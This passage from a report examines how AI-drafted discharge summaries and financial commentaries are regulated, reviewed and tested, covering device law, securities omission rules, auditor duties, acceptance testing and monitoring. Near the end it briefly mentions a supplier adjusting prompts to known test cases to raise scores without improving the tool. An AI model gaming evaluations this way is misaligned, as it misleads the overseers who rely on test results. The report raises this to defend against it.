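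A manufacturer can still argue that its tool only documents care and is therefore not a device. EU guidance excludes software that merely stores, transmits or searches for information. A language model that chooses what to include does more than that, but it must also have a medical purpose to be a device. Two similar products could therefore differ in status. The MHRA notes that the EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so a product's status could also differ within the UK.

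Device status also affects duties under the EU's AI Act. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if the device needs independent certification. A Class IIa drafting tool would normally qualify, but a self-declared Class I tool would not under this route. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act mentions automation bias, so it is more explicit than the FDA's conditions about the weakness of human review.

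These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027 under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from many of the Act's direct requirements. Manufacturers should check the current law before planning around either date.

### Omissions and evidence that review works

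The table compares what the rules demand on the two points that matter most for a draft that a professional will sign.

| Rules | Omissions | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|
| UK Class I device rules | Part of the manufacturer's own risk assessment; no set limit | No set test of how many errors reviewers catch |
| NHS safety standards and guidance | A hazard to consider; buyers of scribes should ask for rates | Training, accountability and attention to automation bias |
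| FDA exemption | No requirement | The professional must be able to review the basis for recommendations |
| California's AB 3030 | No requirement | Review removes the duty to disclose; no proof that it works |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Covered only by general duties on risk and accuracy | The design must support oversight; no set detection rate |

The NHS guidance is the most specific about omissions, but it only advises buyers and lets suppliers choose how to count omissions. The AI Act has the most extensive review requirements, though they apply only to tools classed as high-risk.

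In Britain and California, a promise of human review helps exempt a tool or its user from a legal duty. This is reasonable because a doctor who checks a draft can prevent harm that unsupervised software would cause. Requiring full device certification for every tool that shortens a note could also keep useful products from hospitals whose existing summaries are poor. But lighter treatment depends on the review being effective, and regulators have not asked anyone to show that it is.

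Regulators could require any supplier that relies on clinician review to report how many serious omissions its tool makes and what share of them clinicians find under normal working conditions. This would fit the risk better than a choice between full certification and none, and it could apply whether or not the tool is a medical device. Leaving out a nodule that is in the record would then count as much as adding a drug that is not.

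## Review and legal duties for financial reports

Securities law has long dealt with misleading omissions, though it treats some much more strictly than others. Several people review a company's commentary before investors see it, whereas a discharge summary may be checked by only one doctor.

### From draft to filing

Suppose the invented company's shares trade in the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates listed companies, and a model drafts the commentary for its annual report. Job titles and routines vary, but the draft would typically go through these hands:

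| Reviewer | Main check | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer, usually an accountant or analyst | Compares the figures with the accounts and supplies reasons for changes | Often an internal checklist |
| Controller, who runs the accounting department | Confirms that the commentary matches the final accounts | The annual report, as chief accounting officer |
| Disclosure committee of finance, legal and other senior staff | Considers whether investors need to know anything else | Often an internal confirmation for the chief executive and finance chief |
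| Chief executive and finance chief | Read the report and question the people behind it | The annual report and a personal certification |
| Outside auditor | Audits the accounts and reads the commentary | An opinion on the accounts, not the commentary |

Most of the directors also sign the annual report. The SEC recommends a disclosure committee but does not require one.

The preparer or controller should catch an error such as "margin fell by 2%". The disclosure committee is more likely to notice that a covenant waiver is missing, because its members may include the lawyer or treasurer who negotiated it. This is an advantage over a hospital ward, where the signing doctor may never have met the radiologist. But the committee benefits only if it starts its review from the year's events rather than from the draft.

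Several reviewers should catch more errors than one. In the experiment with patient messages, at most 35% of physicians noticed any given error. If three financial reviewers each independently had a 35% chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.65³, or 27%. But later reviewers may assume that the earlier ones did the checking, so the chance could be much closer to 65%.

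Explanations for changes in the figures need particular care, because a preparer who investigates a fall in profit may find a mistake in the accounts. Suppose a company's operating profit fell by 6m, and 1m of that fall came from recording an invoice twice. If a model writes that "higher wages reduced profit", the explanation sounds complete and nobody looks for the duplicate.

Crowe's *AI for ICFR* (internal control over financial reporting) distinguishes using AI as a productivity aid from relying on its output as part of a control. A company that accepts the model's explanation as proof that someone investigated the figures is using that explanation as a control, perhaps without realising it.

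### What the officers certify

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. The U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* requires them to certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and does not omit a material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They must also certify that the financial information fairly presents the company's position and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. The law makes no exception for text that software drafted.

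The words "based on the officer's knowledge" leave a gap, because a finance chief who has never heard of the waiver could sign honestly. Other rules narrow it by making the company maintain two overlapping sets of controls:

- **Internal control over financial reporting** is meant to keep the accounts reliable. Management assesses it every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives an opinion on it too.
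- **Disclosure controls** cover everything in the report, including the commentary. They are meant to bring important information, such as a waiver, to the people who decide what to publish. Management evaluates these controls, but the auditor gives no opinion on them.

The commentary therefore depends mostly on the controls that no outsider tests.

Under a related criminal law, an officer who knowingly gives a false certification faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the act was wilful. An honest failure to spot an AI error falls well short of knowing or wilful misconduct. Carter Ledyard's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's review of five years of enforcement, found the SEC reluctant to pursue certification breaches unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. This may change, as the SEC named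 the head of a new enforcement unit for financial reporting and accounting in August 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), though the unit's announced focus is fraud and general misconduct, not AI.

A company can't avoid liability for a statement in its financial report by pointing out that a model wrote it. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a case about the main rule against securities fraud, the Supreme Court decided that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. The Court gave the example of a speechwriter, who drafts the words but doesn't control what the speaker says, and a language model that drafts a report is in much the same position.

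### Half-truths and pure omissions

That fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, dates from 1942. It bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the company's own statements misleading. The Supreme Court settled how far the ban on omissions goes in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids such as No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

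Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie, arguing that the company had broken Item 303. This SEC rule on management commentary requires companies to disclose known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect their results. An appeals court agreed that a breach of Item 303 could by itself support a claim under Rule 10b-5.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Investors who sue under this part of the rule must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (Sotomayor, 2024) distinguishes a half-truth, which is true as far as it goes but lacks a critical qualification, from a pure omission, where the company says nothing on the subject. In its example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he says nothing to his parents and tells a half-truth if he says that he had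 dessert.

For the invented company, the result depends on what the rest of the commentary says about borrowing:

| Commentary that omits the waiver | Likely treatment under Rule 10b-5(b) |
|---|---|
| "Revenue grew by 5% and operating margin fell to 10%." | Pure omission, because neither statement concerns the company's loans |
| "Our bank loans run until 2029 and meet our funding needs." | Probably a half-truth, if the lender could have demanded early repayment without the waiver |
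| "We complied with all our loan covenants." | Untrue, if the company had breached one |

A language model could easily turn the first case into the second. Stock phrases about borrowing are common in financial reports, and one of the fine-tuned models that Li and Liu tested added "maintained stable debt levels" without support in its source. Reviewers should check even a harmless-looking sentence of this kind against the loan notes, because it may make the omission of the waiver unlawful.

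If the annual report discloses the waiver in a note to the accounts a few pages after the commentary, the company can respond to a claim by investors by arguing that it hid nothing. This defence would be weaker for an earnings announcement released before investors had the notes.

Investors also have to show that the company meant to deceive them or, in most courts, that it was reckless. An unnoticed omission in an AI draft might not meet either standard. A company would find it much harder to defend publishing unchecked drafts after warnings that the tool often left out loan terms.

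*Macquarie* does not make pure omissions lawful. The SEC can still enforce Item 303, and since 2003 it has advised companies in its guidance to discuss actual or reasonably likely covenant breaches if they are material. Investors can also sue under a different law, section 11 of the Securities Act, if a registration statement for new shares omits a material fact that the rules require. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

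The ruling means that a commentary with nothing about debt can expose a company to fewer private lawsuits than one that mentions debt but leaves out the waiver, even though a reader who needs to know about the waiver would not learn of it from either.

### Why a small number can matter

All these duties concern material facts. Under the Supreme Court's test, which the SEC's staff quote in their 1999 bulletin on materiality, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Auditors use the same definition when they assess uncorrected errors, as PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* explains. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of US-listed companies.)

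Accountants often start with a percentage, such as 5% of profit, when judging whether a misstatement is material. The SEC bulletin accepts this as a first step but not as a safe harbour, according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert*. A smaller misstatement can still be material if it hides a change in trend or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turns a loss into a profit, or affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement.

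Suppose another of the company's loans requires an operating profit of at least 41.5m. The accounts show 42m, but the correct figure is 41.2m:

- Size of the error: 42 − 41.2 = 0.8m
- Share of the correct profit: 0.8 / 41.2 = 1.9%
- Result: the company appears to meet the condition by 0.5m, but has missed it by 0.3m

The error is well below 5%, yet it hides a breach of the loan agreement.

The covenant waiver may have no effect on profit, so software that ranked facts by their size in the accounts could put it last. A check for material omissions therefore has to consider what kind of fact is missing, as the SEC's list does, and someone has to apply that list to the company's own loans and forecasts. The bulletin is staff guidance, but the Supreme Court's definition is binding.

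### What the auditor does with the commentary

An auditor tests the accounts against evidence such as bank confirmations, contracts and invoices, but has a much lighter duty towards the commentary. PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), a binding standard for audits of US-listed companies, requires the auditor to read the commentary and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts. The auditor has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate" it.

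If the auditor finds a material inconsistency, they first determine whether the accounts or the audit report needs correcting. If neither does, the auditor asks the company to change the commentary. If the company refuses, the auditor must tell the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) and consider stronger steps. These include describing the problem in the audit report, refusing to let the company use that report in the document, and resigning.

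In the fictional company's draft, "margin fell by 2%" conflicts with the income statement, so an attentive auditor should notice it. An invented cause, such as higher energy costs, is harder to catch. The auditor doesn't have to investigate the cause, but should raise it with the company if it conflicts with something they learned during the audit. If the commentary doesn't mention the waiver at all, that probably isn't an inconsistency, because the note doesn't contradict anything in the commentary.

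The duty also depends on where the text appears. PCAOB's *AI 20* ("AI" here means auditing interpretation) explains that the standard does not require auditors to read other information on a website, even if the site includes the audited accounts. The standard covers only documents that contain audited accounts, so it does not cover an earnings announcement without them.

Many other countries use an international standard, ISA 720 (Revised), which took effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2016. It requires audit reports to describe the auditor's work on such information and state that the audit opinion does not cover it, according to FM magazine's *Revised IAASB standard increases auditors’ involvement with “other information”*. It goes further than the American standard by requiring auditors to compare the commentary with what they learned during the audit. Its definition of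 a misstatement also includes omitting information readers need to understand a matter the commentary discusses. That would cover a misleadingly incomplete account of loans, but perhaps not a commentary that leaves loans out entirely.

### What regulators have said about AI

The duties to certify reports, maintain controls and avoid misleading investors are binding but do not mention AI. Recent statements about AI are mostly guidance on how to meet these duties.

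The newest came from Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, on 3 December 2026. Its full title, given in Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Days earlier, President Trump had said that the SEC planned to make the term mandatory, according to Bramwell's *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (2026).

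观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026) reports Hohl as saying that management cannot pass responsibility for its accounts or controls to a technology supplier. Companies should use more human review until a system has proved reliable. They may later stop checking every output in real time, but they must keep overseeing the system. Hohl describes overreliance on AI tools as a failure of human accountability.

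This is sensible advice, and it allows that companies may not always check every line. But a company needs a way to decide when a tool is reliable enough for lighter review. A tool with a record of correct figures might still leave out covenant waivers, so a company that relied on that record could relax its review on the wrong evidence.

Hohl's statement adds no new legal duty. He noted in an earlier statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, that staff statements have no legal force. His office had also decided against detailed rules. Michal Dusza, one of his deputies, said in June 2026 that the tools were too varied and changing too quickly for such rules (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). Dusza asked whether managers knew which of their suppliers used AI, whether they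 could rely on the data going into it, and how often they updated their risk assessments. He was also concerned that employees throughout a company can now build or change AI tools, whereas only a small group could change older financial systems.

A year earlier, another SEC accountant, Anita Doutt, had stressed the importance of being able to retrace an AI system's steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). For a commentary, that could mean keeping the source record, the instructions, the first draft and every later edit. Such a file would show whether the model omitted the waiver or a person deleted it.

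Companies can get more practical help from COSO, a group of accounting and finance bodies whose framework is the most common one companies use to evaluate internal control. COSO (2026) published voluntary guidance on generative AI in February. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* explains that the guidance links risks and controls to what a system does, such as extracting data or reconciling transactions. The guidance also suggests tracking measures such as confidence scores and accuracy dashboards, but KPMG's *COSO releases gen AI roadmap* (2026) points out that companies will need to validate these measures too.

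Auditors also have new guidance. In November 2025 Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said the board had fallen behind on AI and that audit firms needed clear principles (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*). In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid that advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Staff at the international ethics board for accountants published a paper on AI and other technologies in July (Cohn, 2026, *IESBA reports on ethics for accountants using new tech*).

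The following statements by other regulators also rely largely on existing duties:

| Regulator | Date | Main point | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers | December 2025 | Firms should consider testing generative AI, logging its prompts and outputs, and having people review its work | Guidance |
| Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator | June 2025 | Gives auditors an example of using an AI tool and explains how to document such tools | Guidance |
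| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms and markets | September 2025 | Plans no extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones | Policy statement |
| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU body | May 2024 | Investment firms' managers remain responsible when the firm uses AI to serve retail clients | Guidance on binding EU rules |

FINRA's existing rule on brokers' communications is binding and treats omissions much as Rule 10b-5 does. A broker may not leave out a material fact if the omission would make the message misleading.

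The FRC also reviewed how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools and found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

Investors may not learn that a model drafted the commentary. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, an advisory committee has recommended that the SEC ask companies to define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it and report its material effects. The recommendation is not binding, and the SEC's chairman and two other commissioners were sceptical. Even if the SEC adopted it, a company would not necessarily have to label AI-drafted text.

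### How finance compares with medicine

Finance has some protections that hospitals lack. In double-entry bookkeeping, staff record each transaction in at least two accounts, so the totals must balance, and they can compare the cash balance with the bank's records. An independent auditor then tests the accounts. Finance also has a written test of which omissions matter, while the clinical rules leave that decision to hospitals and suppliers.

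These protections are strongest for figures based on completed transactions. Accounts also contain estimates, such as how much customers will fail to pay, and balancing the books cannot show that an estimate is right. O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, reports that companies now use AI for estimates and judgements that auditors review. If a model helps produce an estimate and then describes it in the commentary, the commentary will match the estimate even if the estimate is poor.

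Medicine has better evidence than finance on how well reviewers catch errors. The financial studies described earlier tested models and automated checks, but did not measure how often a preparer, controller or finance chief misses an error in an AI draft. More reviewers, legal duties and an auditor are good reasons to expect fewer errors in published reports, but they don't establish the error rate.

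Individual failures show only that professional review can miss errors. *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) points to recent cases in which large firms failed to control hallucinations. In October 2025, for example, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic had noticed the errors. The report was about welfare policy, not a company's accounts, but the firm also does audits.

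The invented references were visible on the page, unlike a waiver that a draft leaves out. A company could measure how often its finance staff would notice such an omission by repeating the patient-message experiment with its own controllers and drafts.

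## Testing a tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

A hospital can run an acceptance test before it buys a drafting tool. The tool drafts summaries of past stays, reviewers count the errors, and the hospital decides whether the drafts are accurate enough. A supplier's published error rate is a poor substitute because these rates vary widely.

### Setting up an acceptance test

Suppose the hospital that treated the pneumonia patient is considering a drafting tool. The hospital first writes down the intended use. For example, the tool might draft the hospital course and follow-up plan for adult medical patients from notes, test results and medication orders, and the treating doctor would edit the draft. The test must use the same types of input, because a test on free-text notes alone would not show how the tool handles a note that conflicts with a medication order.

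Next, the hospital chooses what to compare the drafts with. Comparing them with its doctors' current summaries shows whether patients would be better or worse off, but if those summaries are poor, a tool could pass this test and still leave out many scan recommendations. Comparing the drafts with an ideal, such as a list of the facts a GP needs from each record, shows how much is still wrong. The hospital can do both by checking the draft and the doctor's summary against the same list.

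The test cases should include difficult ones. The UCSF and Imperial studies covered mainly short, straightforward stays. A hospital that wants to know how well the tool works for long stays and for patients on many medicines needs to include extra cases of both and report them separately. Suppose reviewers find serious omissions in 6 of 100 long stays and 1 of 100 other stays. The rate across all 200 cases is 3.5%, but if only one discharge in ten follows a long stay, the rate for the whole hospital is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%.

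Reviewers also need written definitions of each type of error and of serious harm. The grading guide by Fox and colleagues would be a reasonable start.

Two clinicians then review each document independently, without knowing who or what wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. The two reviewers should list the important facts from the record before they open the document, so that they can spot omissions.

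Finally, the hospital sets a limit on serious omissions, and a tool that exceeds it fails regardless of its other scores. A pass mark based on average harm could miss serious errors. In the emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues studied, the average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, meaning possible permanent harm.

These steps test the unedited drafts. The hospital can also test the review by having its doctors edit and sign some of the drafts under normal time pressure and then counting the errors that remain.

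### How many summaries to check

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen drafts and find no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. With 30,000 discharges a year, that could still mean up to 300 drafts with a serious error. After a clean result, dividing 3 by the number of drafts gives a quick estimate of the limit. A clean result in the 100 long stays would only rule out rates above about 3% for that group.

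A supplier might claim a rate of one in 10,000. To support this with 95% confidence, reviewers would need a clean result in *n* drafts, where:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 30,000

At ten minutes per draft, two reviewers would spend a combined 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. Testing the rate that Pieces advertised before its settlement would require ten times as many drafts.

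This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers find every serious error. In the CARE study, clinicians without help highlighted only about half of the omissions. If the reviewers in an acceptance test also miss half, the limits double:

| Serious errors found in 300 drafts | Highest likely rate if reviewers find them all | Highest likely rate if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
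| 3 | 2.6% | 5.1% |

A second reviewer helps. If each reviewer independently missed half the errors, the two together would miss a quarter, and the limit after a clean result would be about 1.3%. The benefit is smaller in practice because an omission that one doctor overlooks is often hard for another to see too.

The hospital can measure how often its reviewers miss omissions by deleting an important fact from, say, 20 extra drafts and mixing these in with the others. If reviewers find ten of the 20 planted omissions, the best estimate of the share they catch is 50%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

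A company that publishes four financial commentaries a year would need 75 years to collect 300, so it can only approximate the test. It can do this by drafting commentaries from past accounts, including those of its subsidiaries, and checking whether the drafts mention facts such as a covenant waiver. It should not treat several drafts from the same accounts as independent cases.

### Rating quality with PDSQI-9

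A hospital can check the general quality of AI summaries with an existing form, PDSQI-9. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, adapted it from an older form for doctors' notes. Several of the developers work for Epic, which sells such summaries. Reviewers score each summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: whether it is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, and whether it cites its sources and draws the facts together. For the ninth item, they record whether it contains stigmatising language.

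Under the item on thoroughness, an omission is "pertinent" if the reader needs to act on the missing information, and "potentially pertinent" if the information is merely useful to know. In the form's example, a consultant's request for the GP to arrange a bone scan is pertinent, but a scan that the consultant has already ordered is only potentially pertinent. By this rule, leaving out the nodule is pertinent if the GP has to arrange the CT scan. If the hospital has booked it, the omission might count for less, although the GP could not then step in if the appointment fell through.

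A summary with one pertinent omission and no other gaps scores 3 for thoroughness. If it scores 5 on the other seven qualities, its average is:

(7 × 5 + 3) / 8 = 4.75 out of 5

A draft that omits the nodule could therefore get an excellent average score, so the hospital would still need its separate limit on serious omissions.

Seven physicians tested the form by completing 779 evaluations of summaries that three models had written from free-text notes. The main reliability score was 0.867 out of 1, but it applies to the average of several raters. Agreement between individual raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.575 overall, 0.421 for thoroughness and 0.394 for accuracy, so one doctor's rating is weak evidence that a draft is complete. Summaries of longer notes scored lower for thoroughness, and raters disagreed more about those scores, which is another reason to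 include long stays in the sample.

The junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes per evaluation. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini filled in the form in 22 seconds, at a cost of about 5 cents per summary. Its reliability score against the physicians was 0.818 on 40 test summaries and 0.710 on a different summarisation task. Having several models discuss the scores slightly lowered agreement with the physicians, to 0.768. In one case, two of the models gave a summary 5 for organisation, so the coordinating model did too. The physicians and o3-mini working alone had both given it 3.

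The 0.818 may overstate the judge's ability. The researchers had told the models to make deliberate mistakes in many of the summaries, and it is easier to agree on the ranking of very good and very bad texts than of drafts that are all fairly good. The score also combines all the qualities, which can hide poor performance on one of them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another comparison, in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately. For discharge summaries, thoroughness is the most important criterion to validate, since ordinary LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions.

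### How strictness changes the count

The result of an acceptance test depends on the reviewers' standard as well as on the tool. *One note in three* measures how large this effect can be. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, many of them with actors as patients, through three commercial AI scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The scribes worked only from the conversation, so their error rates may not apply to tools that draft from records.

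A model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each of these, with a third breaking ties. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, the share falls to 24.8%. Because the searches overlapped, the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

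In one consultation, an ECG (a heart tracing) still had to be arranged, but the note recorded it as done. A GP who read the same mistake in a discharge summary might not chase the test. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack.

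The researchers then had the same model review a sample of the possible errors again, using the same evidence but different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A hospital comparing two suppliers therefore has to give both sets of drafts to the same reviewers with the same instructions, and should write those instructions down before seeing any results.

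Human checks did not settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, but both also accepted every finding they saw that the panel had rejected. Either the panel was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when someone suggests an error. An acceptance test can guard against the second possibility by including some false suggestions.

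### A randomised trial of Epic's summaries

An acceptance test on past cases cannot show whether doctors will use a tool or find that it helps. For that, a hospital can give it to some clinicians and not others. UCLA did this with Epic's outpatient chart summaries in a 90-day trial with 284 clinicians, which began on 23 February 2026 according to Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) gives the results from a preprint by Chin, Zhu and colleagues:

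| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries generated | 74,474 |
| Summaries clinicians interacted with | 14.2% overall; 21.5% in month 1, 10.5% in month 3 |
| Reported task load | 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale |
| Time saved per charting encounter | 1.2 seconds |
| Users with concerns about inaccuracy or the tool's limits | 57.1% |

The lower task load counts in the tool's favour, even without a meaningful time saving. But the clinicians knew whether they had the tool and rated their own workload, so their expectations may have contributed to the difference. The difference is also surprisingly large for a tool they mostly ignored, though help with a few very long charts might explain it.

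The outcomes UCLA registered do not include errors in the summaries or harm to patients, so the trial can't show whether the clinicians' concerns about accuracy were justified. A trial of discharge summaries would need a blinded check of the signed documents.

### What happens when the model changes

A tool can also change after a hospital accepts it, because suppliers replace models and edit prompts. NHS England studied such changes in Safe Summarisation, a prototype built on the same national data platform as its discharge summary tool. NHS England ran the tests in the AI Airlock, an MHRA programme that trials ways to regulate medical AI. The programme published the results in July 2026.

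Safe Summarisation first extracts word-for-word quotes from free-text notes, and software checks that they match the source. The model then writes a summary from the quotes and lists points for the clinician to check. NHS England used artificial notes throughout, and an LLM judge scored the summaries.

| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet | More complete and concise, but less readable |
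| Prompt told the model it was a senior consultant | More complete |
| Prompt told the model it was an administrative assistant | More readable |
| A new disease appeared halfway through a four-week period | No detectable change |
| Same new disease, with symptoms and other context removed from the notes | Less complete |

The newer model's text seems to have become harder to read because it packed more information into each section. Whether the added information is worth the harder reading depends on the reader, and can't be determined by an automatic score. The second and third tests show that adding a few sentences to a prompt can measurably change what a tool writes, so a hospital should ask its supplier to report prompt edits as well as new models.

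NHS England processed the same notes 500 times. The completeness score, which a hospital would most need for detecting omissions, varied widely, and the team concluded that its method was probably inadequate. The score for whether the notes supported the summary was perfect every time. NHS England took this as a sign that the safeguards were working, but a judge that missed errors could produce the same result.

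In an alternative method, clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the answers are. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is 0. This method would catch the missing nodule only if a question asked about unexpected scan findings. The similarity measure, BERTScore, is also a weak test of factual accuracy, as Croxford and colleagues point out, so it might score "ramipril stopped" and "ramipril continued" as a close match.

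The new disease went unnoticed partly because the drafting model could infer what it was from the surrounding symptoms, which is reassuring. But the disease was new to both the drafting model and the judge, so the judge was poorly equipped to detect a mistake about it. NHS England concluded that monitoring for unusual input and responding quickly to users' feedback would work better than relying on the judge.

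The tests also explored a plan that sets out in advance which changes a supplier may make and what evidence each one needs. New UK provisions for such plans do not cover Class I devices, and NHS England intends to register Safe Summarisation as Class I, so following a plan would be voluntary. NHS England warns that many small changes can add up to a substantially different product. To detect this, a hospital can compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally accepted.

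### What to log in use

For each summary, the hospital should keep the record as the model received it, the first draft, the signed text, and the versions of the model and prompt. Without the versions, it can't connect a rise in errors to an update. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so a buyer may have to require one in the contract.

Each source of information about errors has its own blind spot:

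| What to log | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edits before signing | Sections that doctors keep correcting | Errors the doctor did not notice |
| Corrections after signing | Errors that passed review | Errors nobody has noticed yet |
| Complaints and questions from GPs | Unclear plans and conflicting medicines | Facts the GP never knew about |
| Regular audits against the record | Omissions, including unnoticed ones | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
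| Repeat tests after a model change | New types of error | Problems that the test cases do not contain |

Safe Summarisation reports that, in a related project that tracked edits, the amount of editing reflected one model change that users disliked. A fall in editing is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them carefully. The hospital could find out which by auditing a sample of drafts that doctors signed unchanged.

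Voluntary reporting tends to decline over time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a European university hospital that grew from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users, yet received less feedback than it had during the pilot. A hospital could easily mistake such a drop in complaints for an improvement in the tool.

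Regular audits do not depend on anyone noticing an error or choosing to report it. Reviewers who check 25 random summaries a month against the full record will have checked 300 after a year. But this is a slow way to detect a bad update. If an update raised the rate of serious errors to 5%, there would be a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) that the next month's sample contained none.

The hospital should repeat the acceptance test before it switches to a new model, using the same cases and instructions, and keep the old version available so it can switch back. It should hide some cases from the supplier and add new ones each year, because a supplier that adjusts its prompt to suit known cases may raise the score without improving the tool. Automated checks also need retesting, as the results from Panda's benchmark showed.

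To catch omissions like the nodule, the hospital can also search its radiology reports for recommended repeat scans and check whether those patients' discharge summaries mention them. A second search after the due date would show which scans nobody had booked, while there may still be time to call the patient back.
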